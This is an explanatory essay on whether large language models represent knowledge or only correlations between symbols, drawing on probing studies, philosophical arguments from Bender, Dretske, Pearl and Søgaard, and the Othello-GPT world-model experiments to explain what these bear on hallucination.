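# Do large language models represent knowledge or only correlations between symbols, and what does the answer mean for hallucination?

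## What a language model is trained to do, and what is in dispute

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer many factual questions correctly but occasionally give a false answer in the same confident tone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

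Some argue that errors like this show the model has learned only which words tend to follow which, and represents nothing about people or birthdays. Others argue that the model does represent facts about the world but lacks this one, and that there is a narrower explanation for why it answered anyway. Both sides agree on how the training works.

### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next, so it is called a next-token predictor. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary simplified to four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

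Training compares the model's prediction with the word that actually comes next in the text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. If the next word is "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the penalty is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. A model that gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a penalty of zero. The training procedure then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Nobody labels the sentences as true or false, so correctly predicting the next word lowers the penalty just as much in a false sentence as in a true one.

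The program writes by drawing a token from the probabilities, adding it to the text and computing the probabilities again. After "So long and thanks for all", the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. Because the draw is usually random, the same question can get different answers, and a model that spreads its probability over many dates will give many dates if asked repeatedly.

Jurafsky and Martin use sentence completions to illustrate what a system could learn from this exercise. Predicting the name of the author of *A Room of One's Own* well takes a fact of literary history, and completing "The square root of 4 is" takes a little arithmetic. If "he" follows "The professor said that" often enough, the model may also come to link professors with men. The penalty is the same in all these cases, so we cannot tell from the training objective alone whether a model has learned a fact or a habit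 of writers.

### Weights, layers and hidden states

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a text into probabilities. The weights hold everything the model has learned, and a conversation in ordinary use does not change them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes their contents as a lossy and biased compression of the training data, so that most output recombines patterns from many sources and only some of it copies a passage outright.

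The model represents each token as a list of numbers and processes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list for the token, drawing on the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last token's hidden state at the final layer. The weights are the same for every text, while the hidden states are computed anew each time, and a fact in the weights can affect an answer only through the hidden states.

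Training a model to predict text at this scale is called pre-training. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. A base model makes a poor assistant because a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and Jurafsky and Martin divide this process into two stages. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, using the same penalty as in pre-training. They then collect pairs of replies in which people have marked one as better, and train the model to produce the kind people preferred.

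According to Lin, post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter to a finished store of information. An assistant's answer therefore reflects both what pre-training put into the weights and what post-training taught the model to do with a question, including one it has no good answer to. Many products also let the model search the web. If a chatbot has just read a person's birthday on a web page, the date is in its input, so a correct answer is little evidence of what the weights contain.

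### Correlation and representation

Two things correlate when the state of one changes the odds on the state of the other. Smoke and fire are the stock example, and Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses them to introduce a measure of the link, mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(X | Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. If there is a fire on half of all days, the entropy is one bit. If smoke appears on exactly those days, seeing whether there is smoke leaves no surprise about fire, so the mutual information is one bit. If smoke were independent of fire, the mutual information would be zero.

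Words correlate with other words in this sense, and they also correlate with the world because people write about it. Broersen (2025) opposes the idea that chatbots act on knowledge, but grants in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* that the models' statements would have been different if the facts had been different.

Correlations are common, so a correlation alone does not make something a representation. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink the printer had in stock. A driver who steers by the map uses its information about the streets, while someone who only mops up milk with it does not. Yetman builds on this distinction to define representation. An internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, if the system can exploit the information, if doing so lets the system behave robustly (it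 still copes when conditions shift a little), and if the state plays a causal part in that behaviour.

The clause about use matters a great deal. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if carrying information were enough for mental representation, nothing in particular would prevent language models from representing the world. But then the ink would count as well, and the claim would be too weak to interest anyone who doubts it. Yetman's stricter version still leaves open whether a model represents things in the world or only features of text.

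Researchers test for representations in two steps. They first train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from the model's hidden states. Yetman gives the example of a translation model that receives sentences in English or French. The researcher trains the probe to identify a sentence's language using only the hidden states at the first layer. If the probe is rarely wrong, those states carry that information. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one might extract something that the model's own later layers cannot. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because a different probe might have found it.

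A probe's success can also be misleading. Yetman recounts an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true from false statements using the hidden states of Meta's LLaMA model. The probes were between 72 and 97 per cent accurate on the original statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, for some probes to below chance. They had probably learned to detect a feature that correlates with truth in the first set of sentences but not in the second.

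The second step is an intervention, in which the researcher changes a hidden state and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In the translation case, the researcher could shift the states of an English sentence towards the values typical of French. If the model then handled the sentence as French, that would be evidence that it uses those states to tell the languages apart, which a probe alone cannot show.

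### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model produces, usually without any sign of doubt. Its plausibility distinguishes it from errors such as misspellings. Kalai and colleagues note that it differs fundamentally from hallucination in human perception. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, one chatbot answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005. The title, the university and the year are all wrong, but none of them would surprise a reader in the field.

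Some authors define hallucination differently, as a statement with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. The two definitions can classify a lucky guess differently. A model that guesses a birthday correctly has not said anything false, but it may have produced the date the same way it produces wrong ones.

### Three questions that the dispute runs together

Lin thinks the slogan "just autocomplete" and talk of "proto-minds" both take a real feature of language models and wrongly treat it as an account of the whole. Part of the trouble is that the question "does the model know this?" can mean at least three things.

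Asking whether a language model represents knowledge can mean asking whether its weights contain information about the world. There is little dispute left about this. For *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a project of Saeed and Razniewski, language models wrote an encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles without searching or consulting any reference work while writing, and the researchers then checked a sample claim by claim. The article on the Association for Computational Linguistics correctly gives its founding year as 1962. How much of such an encyclopedia is true has to be checked, but the weights plainly contain some information about the world.

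The question can also mean whether the model holds the information in a form that it uses. Broersen doubts that it does, and his main evidence is chess. Chatbots would recite the rules perfectly, including the obscure ones, and then make an illegal move in the middle of a decent game. He concludes that the stated rules never guided the play. That seems too quick a conclusion to draw from behaviour alone. Yetman gives the example of a driver who fails to reach a school. She may have no map, or she may have a perfectly good one and have run into roadworks. Reaching the school wouldn't prove she had a map either, since she might have tried every street. Answering the question therefore requires looking inside the model.

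The question can also mean whether having the information, even in usable form, amounts to knowledge. That depends on what knowledge requires, and no probe can decide it. The traditional candidates are belief and justification. Yetman defends the view that language models have representations but deliberately leaves this question open.

A printed almanac shows that containing information, using it and knowing it are different. The almanac contains thousands of birthdays, but nothing in it uses them, and nobody supposes that the book knows when Einstein was born. Broersen makes a similar point about texts, which we say contain knowledge although only their authors believe anything. If the almanac were connected to a simple program that printed a birthday card for each person on the right day, the information would guide behaviour, but most people would still hesitate to say that the machine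 knew any birthdays. Showing that a language model uses the information it contains therefore doesn't show that it knows things, and a proof that it knows nothing would not show that its weights contain no facts.

### The two positions, and why both appeal to confident error

On the correlational view, a language model only predicts text. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a bare model may in some sense know that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but that this is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Broersen adds that more training only hides this difference. On this view, we should expect hallucinations, because the model keeps following the patterns of language even when the content is far from the truth.

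The opposing view is that predicting text well enough requires a model to learn much of what the text is about. Jurafsky and Martin write that models gain knowledge of language and the world through prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, argues that most methods in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Kalai and colleagues argue that producing one word at a time is statistically no more significant in a model than in a human speaker. They attribute hallucinations to the statistics of rare facts and to tests that reward guessing.

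Errors are better evidence for deciding between these camps than correct answers, which both can explain. One camp can credit a correct answer to stored facts, and the other can reply that the word pattern happened to be true. The correlational side points to the wrong birthday because it is a real calendar date, in the requested format, and looks just like a right answer. They would expect this error from a model that had learned the form of an answer but had no access to the facts.

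The other side points to which facts models get wrong. Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom make mistakes about Einstein's birthday, which many texts mention. A system with no information about birthdays would be right about one time in 365 for anyone, including Einstein. Total ignorance therefore cannot explain the models' errors. But this shows only that the information is in the weights, which a sophisticated defender of the correlation view can accept.

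The harder evidence concerns what happens inside the model when it answers. If the same process produces right and wrong answers, and no hidden state that the model uses marks the difference, the correlational side has a strong case that the assurance is empty. If the hidden states do separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and changing those states can switch the model between answering and saying "I don't know", then the model has some usable information about the limits of its information. DeepSeek-V3 needed such information to follow the instruction to reply only if it knew. It gave a date all three times, which is equally consistent with lacking that information and with having it but guessing anyway.

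## The argument that correlations between symbols leave a model ignorant

Written out in steps, the correlational view becomes an argument about hallucination:

1. Training gives a language model only correlations between symbols.
2. Correlations between symbols carry no information about what the symbols stand for.
3. A system with no information about a subject is ignorant of it.
4. A language model is therefore ignorant of the world, so its right answers are luck and its wrong ones are to be expected.

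Few people defend all four steps in these words, but several come close. Alvarado (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know*, writes that even when models produce true sentences, "they do so accidentally", and he regards hallucination as a direct consequence of their design. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, also think that hallucination is intrinsic to the architecture. On their account, a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, but not that Paris is the capital of France. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, reports a shorter, popular version of the argument. When the journalist Kelsey Piper described the extra training that chatbots receive, readers objected that it only adds layers to a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction.

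Alvarado traces the idea of learning from symbols alone to the linguist Zellig Harris, who proposed in 1954 that we can infer a word's meaning from the words that occur around it. Programs apply this by recording which words appear within a few places of each word in a body of text, then compressing these records into a list of numbers for each word. In one well-known set of these lists, the words closest to "queen" include "princess", "lady", "Elizabeth" and "king". Alvarado argues that language models refine this method without adding a link from words to things.

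"Elizabeth" is close to "queen" because there were queens called Elizabeth and people wrote about them. Nothing in the meaning of "queen" connects it with that name, which makes the example awkward for his argument.

### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known defence of the view comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

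M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. In one of Bender and Koller's examples, someone who asks "When was Malala Yousafzai born?" is asking about a world that the speaker and the listener share. A model in training sees only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that no number of expressions is enough for it to learn the intents paired with them.

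Bender and Koller illustrate this argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, who is brilliant at statistics but knows no English, taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself. He handles small talk easily. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, he doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, but he gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think O would fail, since a useful answer has to connect the words with real sticks and a real bear.

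The story is a version of the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. He asked how symbols can come to stand for things if a system has only other symbols to go on. Harnad pointed out that someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary alone. *Talking About Large Language Models* draws a similar contrast with infants, who learn to speak among people they already share a world with.

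The bear example turned out to be a poor prediction of what models would be able to say. When Bender and Koller put A's question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice. But this doesn't refute Bender and Koller's thesis, which concerns systems trained only on form. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from data in which people have marked how one text relates to another, and post-training on human preferences arguably provides something similar.

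The octopus story is a weaker argument about hallucination than about understanding. Suppose A mentions every year that her birthday is on 9 May. If she later asks O for the date, he will answer "9 May", and this won't be a fluke, because her messages and his answer would have been different had she been born on 10 May. O may have no idea what a birthday is, but his answer carries information about when hers falls. At most, then, the story shows that he doesn't understand what he is saying, and it gives no reason to think that his right answers are luck. Bender and Koller don't claim otherwise. They write that models learn a reflection of meaning in linguistic form, and that this is very useful.

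*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender et al., 2021) gave the debate its slogan by describing a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words it has observed, using probabilities "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". The paper argues that the text such a system produces is not grounded in any model of the world, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That may be a good reason to deny that the system means anything by its words, but it doesn't settle whether a network trained on descriptions of something builds a model of that thing. Researchers have since tested this question with the board game Othello.

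Bender and Gebru also mention an assumption known as "the model of ignorance". The phrase comes from Spärck Jones (2004), in *Language modelling's generative model*, and it sounds like a verdict on what such systems know. It is actually about the mathematics of machine translation. A source text S and its translation T both express some meaning M. The program has no access to M, so its designers assume that once they have T, the meaning tells them nothing further about S:

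I(S, M | T) = 0

It is the designers who ignore meaning, by leaving it out of their equations. Spärck Jones calls the assumption behind this incorrect but defends it as a first approximation. Bender and Gebru agree that it is false. If so, the source text S and the meaning M remain correlated even for a given T, so S carries information about M. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that text carries no such information.

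### Measuring ignorance in bits

We can test that claim numerically with birthdays. If we ignore 29 February and assume that every other date is equally likely, someone who knows nothing about a person's birthday has an uncertainty of log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. Someone who learns only that Adam Kalai was born in autumn has about 91 possible dates left, or about 6.5 bits. The word "autumn" therefore removes about two bits of uncertainty, even though it doesn't come close to identifying the date.

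Now take a model that puts 98 per cent of its probability on one date and spreads the rest evenly over the other 364. Its entropy is:

−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ (0.02 / 364) ≈ 0.03 + 0.28 = 0.31 bits

Entropy measures only how concentrated the probabilities are, so a low value doesn't show that the model knows the date. The entropy is 0.31 bits whether the favoured date is right or wrong. The surprisal of the true date, which is the training penalty with the logarithm taken to base 2, measures how well the model does. It is 0.03 bits if the favoured date is right and about 14 bits if it is wrong, because the model then gave the true date a probability of about 0.0055 per cent.

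A misleading correlation can therefore make a model's predictions worse than those of someone who knows nothing. Even a model that gives the true date a probability of 0.1 per cent has a surprisal of about 10 bits, compared with 8.5 bits for someone who treats every date as equally likely. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, gives an example of how this could happen. Two models complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it has linked doors with slamming and the other because it has linked them with Benny. Both are right this time, but the second will do badly on a sentence about Benny reading a book.

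A single birthday cannot show whether a model has information or got lucky, so we should average its surprise over many people. If the average is below 8.5 bits, the model's probabilities carry information about birthdays. Suppose the model always puts 98 per cent on one date, and the date is wrong for a share w of the people we ask about. Its average surprise is then:

0.03 (1 − w) + 14.15 w bits

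The average is 0.31 bits if the model is wrong about 2 per cent of them, and 7.1 bits if it is wrong about half. That is still better than the 8.5 bits of complete ignorance, which the average reaches only when the model is wrong about 60 per cent of the time. So a model can hallucinate very confidently about half the people it is asked about and still hold a fair amount of information about birthdays.

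The second premise implies that the average could never fall below 8.5 bits for anyone. That is false for famous people, since large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, though it may be nearly true for people whom hardly any text mentions. Pre-training also directly lowers the model's surprise at a person's true birthday with every text that gives the date.

### Dretske's stricter condition

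One could reply that a few bits here and there are not what anyone means by having the information. The philosopher Fred Dretske held a view of this kind. He developed it for minds and measuring instruments in a book of 1981, long before there were chatbots, but it gives the correlational side its most exact argument. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, states the condition as follows. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if:

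P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of petrol being there, given the reading, is exactly 1.

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. One is that a signal could otherwise carry two pieces of information separately but not together. If 0.9 were enough, for example, a signal could give each of two facts a probability of 0.91 while the probability that both were true fell below 0.9.

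Copying would also become a problem. Under Dretske's xerox principle, if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. But two steps that are each 0.91 reliable, with independent errors, are together only about 0.83 reliable, so the information would be lost over the chain even though each step preserved it.

Dretske's third reason concerns knowledge. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and he sees no reason to say that they have the information that it is.

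Language models seem to do poorly by this standard. The relevant probability is the chance that a birthday is correct given that the model has answered with it, which may differ from the probability the model itself assigned. A date passes from a registrar to a biographer, then to web pages that copy the biographer, and reaches the answer through training and a random draw of tokens. Each step sometimes introduces errors, so the probability is below 1 and the answer does not carry the information that the person was born on that day. In Jaeger's (2004) summary of Dretske's theory, a person knows something only if the information that it is so causes or sustains their belief, so without that information there is no knowledge.

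The theory nevertheless doesn't support the idea that symbols are empty in themselves. For Dretske, information is objective, and a printed page can carry it whether or not anyone knows how to extract it. Tracks in the snow carry information about animals because they depend regularly on the animals, while tea leaves carry none about the future, even if a reading comes true, because their arrangement doesn't depend on it. The same test distinguishes a lucky guess at a birthday from a remembered date. A model that picks a date at random would have given the same answer whenever the person was born, but one that learned the date from biographies would probably have answered differently if the birthday had been different.

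The statistician and philosopher Patrick Suppes objected to the demand for certainty. In *Probability and information*, he imagines ringing a lawyer who is on holiday. The office doesn't know where the lawyer is, but it has information about his travel plans. No particle counter in a real experiment is 100 per cent efficient, and it would be absurd to conclude that such experiments yield no information. Dretske worries that a chain of imperfect copies breaks the flow of information, but Suppes describes a gradual decay, which he thinks we should expect when real people pass things on.

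Suppes seems right about information in the ordinary sense. Dretske's example of the bag of balls is harder to dismiss if the question is about knowledge, and a defender of the correlational view can keep the strict condition for knowledge. But the condition is hard to defend because it applies to people as well.

### Learning a birthday from other people

People know their birthdays from testimony, such as a parent's word or a birth certificate, because nobody remembers being born. If a registrar gets one date in ten thousand wrong, the date on a certificate has a 0.9999 probability of being right, so under the strict condition the certificate's owner lacks the information about when she was born.

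Dretske recognized that few or no probabilities might be 1, so he counted only relevant possibilities of error. If we may ignore the remote chance that the registrar was careless, it is hard to see why we may not also ignore the chance that all of Einstein's biographers copied the same misprint. A model's answer about Einstein could then meet his standard too. For an obscure person mentioned only once, on a carelessly written web page, the chance of error remains relevant for both the model and a human reader of that page.

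Floridi and colleagues take a different approach and run into a similar difficulty. They compare two routes from a question to a set of statements. In the first, a person consults written sources and interprets them. In the second, a model receives a prompt and produces an output, which a person then interprets. They call a statement a hallucination if the second route produces it and the first does not. For example, a model that says photosynthesis needs "light and carbon dioxide" has left out water but has not hallucinated, while a model that adds "soil" has.

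In their diagram, a separate arrow from people to the world stands for direct experience. Models have no such arrow, which is why Floridi and colleagues say that they circumvent the grounding problem instead of solving it. But the human route that serves as their benchmark runs through written sources and doesn't use the arrow either. The arrow is also missing both when a model correctly outputs "light" and when it wrongly outputs "soil", so its absence cannot explain why one answer is right and the other wrong. Floridi and colleagues themselves list more specific sources of error, including biased data, ambiguous prompts and the random choice of tokens. They also grant that texts mirror the structure of the world because the people who wrote them had contact with it, but they deny that a model which inherits this structure has any grounding of its own.

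Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, argue that knowledge does not need direct contact with its object. They rely on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that evidence is knowledge people use to gain more knowledge. Kepler inferred from Tycho Brahe's observations that the planets move in ellipses. Newton then used Kepler's conclusion as evidence to infer the law of gravitation, without having to repeat Brahe's observations. Physicists also have no direct contact with quarks and learn about them from numbers and graphs on a screen. Gomes and Shyam suggest that the octopus might come to know a good deal about the islands if A and B reported enough of what happened there.

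Their argument requires a model to have beliefs, but only in a thin sense, such as giving consistent answers to the same question. By that measure, DeepSeek-V3 had no belief about Kalai's birthday, since its answer kept changing. They also limit the argument to facts that one can state in sentences, which excludes skills such as knowing how to ride a bicycle.

A model still differs from a daughter who asks her mother when she was born. The daughter knows what days and births are, has some idea of how reliable her mother is, and can check her passport. Floridi and colleagues add that a person who makes a claim is answerable for it, since others can demand reasons. A base model in training has none of this, but the large number of texts is a partial substitute. True reports of Einstein's birthday agree, while mistakes tend to scatter over different dates, so the model gives the true date most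 of the probability. This substitute fails when only one text gives the date, because there is nothing to compare it with.

The testimony reply shows that words can carry information about birthdays, but it does not show that a model handles words the way a careful listener handles testimony, or that the result is knowledge.

In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, Barenholtz accepts that models produce coherent language without any grounding in the world, and argues that human language works the same way. If he is right, the lack of grounding cannot be what separates ignorant models from knowledgeable people.

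### What "predicts the next token" describes

Alexander raises a different objection to the first premise, which infers what a trained model contains from the task it was trained on. He thinks this confuses two levels. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Many neuroscientists also believe that brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input. On that theory, children learn addition partly because it helps them predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but once they have learned it they simply add. Similarly, he argues, next-token prediction shaped the model, but we can infer little from that about how the finished model works.

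His main example comes from researchers at Anthropic who examined how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains, and it represents this count as a position on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions. A separate feature for each possible count would take up about a hundred dimensions, and a single number would be too coarse. To compare the count with the length of the line, the model in effect rotates one curve against another. Nobody would have guessed this mechanism from knowing that the model predicts tokens.

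The example shows that a model trained on prediction can contain more than a table of which token follows which. It is weaker evidence that models represent facts about the world, because line length is a property of the text itself. A sceptic could accept that the model contains the spiral and still deny that it represents anything outside the text. Alexander says only that the inside of a model "probably" looks like a world model, which experiments would have to test.

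Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used a detective novel to illustrate why good prediction might take more than word patterns. To predict the name when the detective reveals the culprit, a model would have to follow the plot. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same case with medical notes. A weak model predicts "fever" after "cough" because the words often occur together. The essay argues that to keep improving, a model must eventually encode a theory of the disease, even though the doctors who wrote the notes only recorded what they saw.

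Søgaard gives one reason why training might have this effect. A model that could memorise its training data would not need a theory, but most models are far too small to do that, so they have to find patterns that let them reconstruct what they cannot store. For example, a model that has learned that a car is a vehicle does not have to store thousands of separate sentences about cars.

This is a good argument where there is a pattern to find, although it doesn't tell us which pattern a model will learn. For example, a reader can often guess the culprit from the habits of the genre. The argument is much less helpful for birthdays, which are arbitrary facts that can't be worked out from other facts by a general rule. Even a perfect theory of Kalai's life and work would not yield his birthday, so a model has to store the date to know it. The limited memory that pushes a model towards a theory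 of diseases can therefore also push it to drop the birthdays of people who are rarely mentioned.

### Matching two languages without a dictionary

Søgaard's main argument concerns reference, the link between words and things. He distinguishes it from the relations between pieces of text, such as that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. He suspects that most critics would concede, if pressed, that models learn these relations, and he tries to show that learning them gives models some reference too.

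The evidence comes from translation. Researchers can train one set of word representations on English and another on German, without paired sentences or a dictionary. Each set is a cloud of points in which related words lie near each other. The two clouds have such similar shapes that a program can align them and match "Hund" with "dog" and "Katze" with "cat". Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only relations within each language, so they must have learned more.

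Bender and Koller anticipated this problem in 2020, writing that their conclusion would seem to be contradicted if such systems became as accurate as those trained on paired translations. They also suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. That reply defends their claim about understanding, but not the claim that word patterns carry no information about what words stand for. The clouds match largely because English and German speakers write about the same world, although shared human habits of description may account for part of the match.

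Matching English with German only links one set of symbols to another, so Søgaard adds studies in which researchers matched language models with image models and with recordings of brain activity, using few or no paired examples. These studies are relevant to another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a system is trained on English text and, separately, on photographs without captions, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller considered this test patently unfair because nothing in the training connects the words with the pictures. But if the two sets of representations have similar shapes, that similarity is a connection the system could use.

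Philosophers have long objected that similarity of structure shows little, because with enough freedom one can find some correspondence between almost any two collections. Søgaard replies that the distances between points in a model are fixed before anyone looks for a match, so there is little freedom to force one. He calls the result weak reference, meaning reference to some other representation of the world, such as a set of images, rather than to the world itself.

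Here too, birthdays are an exception. Dogs have a distinctive place among the things people write about, but 14 March and 15 March appear in nearly the same contexts, so matching shapes would not reveal which is Einstein's birthday. Søgaard himself thinks that proper names get their reference mostly from chains of people who use them, and that only some other words, such as colour words, get it from the structure inside the model.

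### Seeing, doing and Pearl's levels

None of these replies applies to the version of the argument that draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl distinguishes three levels of question: what we can infer about one thing from seeing another (association), what would happen if someone changed something (intervention), and what would have happened if things had gone differently (counterfactuals). He argues that answers at one level do not generally settle questions at a higher one.

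A barometer shows why. Suppose that it reads low on half of all days, that storms come on half of all days, and that the two go together nine times out of ten. Seeing a low reading then makes the probability of a storm 0.9. The same figures would arise if low readings caused storms and if approaching storms caused low readings. But the two theories disagree about what happens when someone pushes the needle down by hand. In Pearl's notation:

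- If readings cause storms, P(storm | do(low)) = 0.9.
- If storms cause readings, P(storm | do(low)) = 0.5.

More observations of barometer readings and storms will never show which causal explanation of the correlation is correct. A model that had learned every correlation between the two could predict the weather very well and still be unable to predict what pushing the barometer's needle would do.

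The same trouble arises with the medical notes. If doctors give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients, the drug will correlate with death in the notes even if it saves lives. A model that predicts the notes well must reproduce that correlation, and it would give dangerous advice if it treated the correlation as the drug's effect.

Text contains more than passive observations, however, because people also write down what happened when they changed things, in reports of clinical trials, repair manuals and recipes. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on Java code could not learn what the code does when it runs. But they acknowledge that public code includes tests which state the output a program should give for a certain input, and that a learner able to interpret these tests could in principle learn from them. A model can likewise learn from a trial report that a drug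 works. Pearl's point therefore has most force when no text reports the intervention and the model would have to work out the result itself.

Answering when Kalai was born requires only an association between his name and a date, not knowledge of what would have happened if he had been born on another day. A model could learn that association from one correct sentence, so the limits of correlation do not explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates, though they may explain why a model misjudges the effect of a drug.

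## A model trained on Othello moves and whether it represents the board

Researchers can't easily use ordinary text to test whether prediction produces anything beyond correlations between words, because nobody can write down everything a text is about. Othello makes the test easier because the moves played so far determine exactly one board, which a short program can work out.

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc has to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs several squares away and change which moves are legal next.

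Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, such as "C4" or "H6". The model starts with random weights and no information about the rules, the colours or the shape of the board, so it would have to learn even that C4 is next to B4 from the games. Whether "C4" is a legal next move depends on the state of the board, which the model never receives as input.

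### Predicting legal moves

The researchers trained one model on about 140,000 championship games between people and another on 20 million computer-generated games in which each move was chosen at random from the legal ones. They then checked, on new games, whether the move each model rated most probable was legal. That move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the model trained on random games, 5.17 per cent for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29 per cent for an untrained model.

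Memorisation doesn't explain this. Every game opens with one of four moves, and the researchers trained another model without the games that open with one of them, C5. The model still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent on games it could not have memorised.

However, legal moves alone don't show that a model represents the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) gives the example of a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 makes legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time, even though it has no information about the board. Such a program would make illegal moves much more often in Othello, as the untrained model's results show, but we still have to look at the hidden states.

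### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from a hidden state whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums, misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares, not much better than on an untrained model. A slightly more powerful probe, a small neural network, misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares at the seventh of the model's eight layers, compared with 26.2 per cent on the untrained model.

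*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a probe of this kind might have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. The comparison with the untrained model partly answers this, because an untrained network also passes on some information about the moves, and the same kind of probe could not turn that into an accurate board. But the trained model might only have passed on the moves in a form that made the board easier for the probe to compute.

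The intervention is better evidence. The researchers took a partial game, chose one square, and adjusted the hidden state in small steps until the probe classified that square differently. They had to repeat this at several layers, because later layers also draw on unedited information and partly undo the change. Then they had the model predict the next move.

For an edited board with ten legal moves, the researchers took the model's ten most probable moves and counted each illegal move among them and each legal move missing from them. The model averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the altered board.

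They also tested the edit on 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The model averaged 0.06 errors on these boards with the edit, compared with 2.59 without it. No game in the training data could have led to one of these boards, so the model could not simply have associated a familiar list of moves with the right continuations.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes failed because they were trained to identify pieces as black or white, rather than as belonging to the player about to move or the opponent. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, while linear probes for black and white never got much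 above 75 per cent.

This coding makes sense for a model that predicts both players' moves with the same weights, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent, not on their colours. To recover the colours, a probe would have to combine ownership with whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and no weighted sum of ownership and turn can express that condition.

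The simpler coding also allows a simpler intervention. For each square, the probe supplies a direction in the space of hidden states that corresponds to "mine", and the researchers add a multiple of it at every layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the hidden state, p is the direction and α sets the size of the change. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73.

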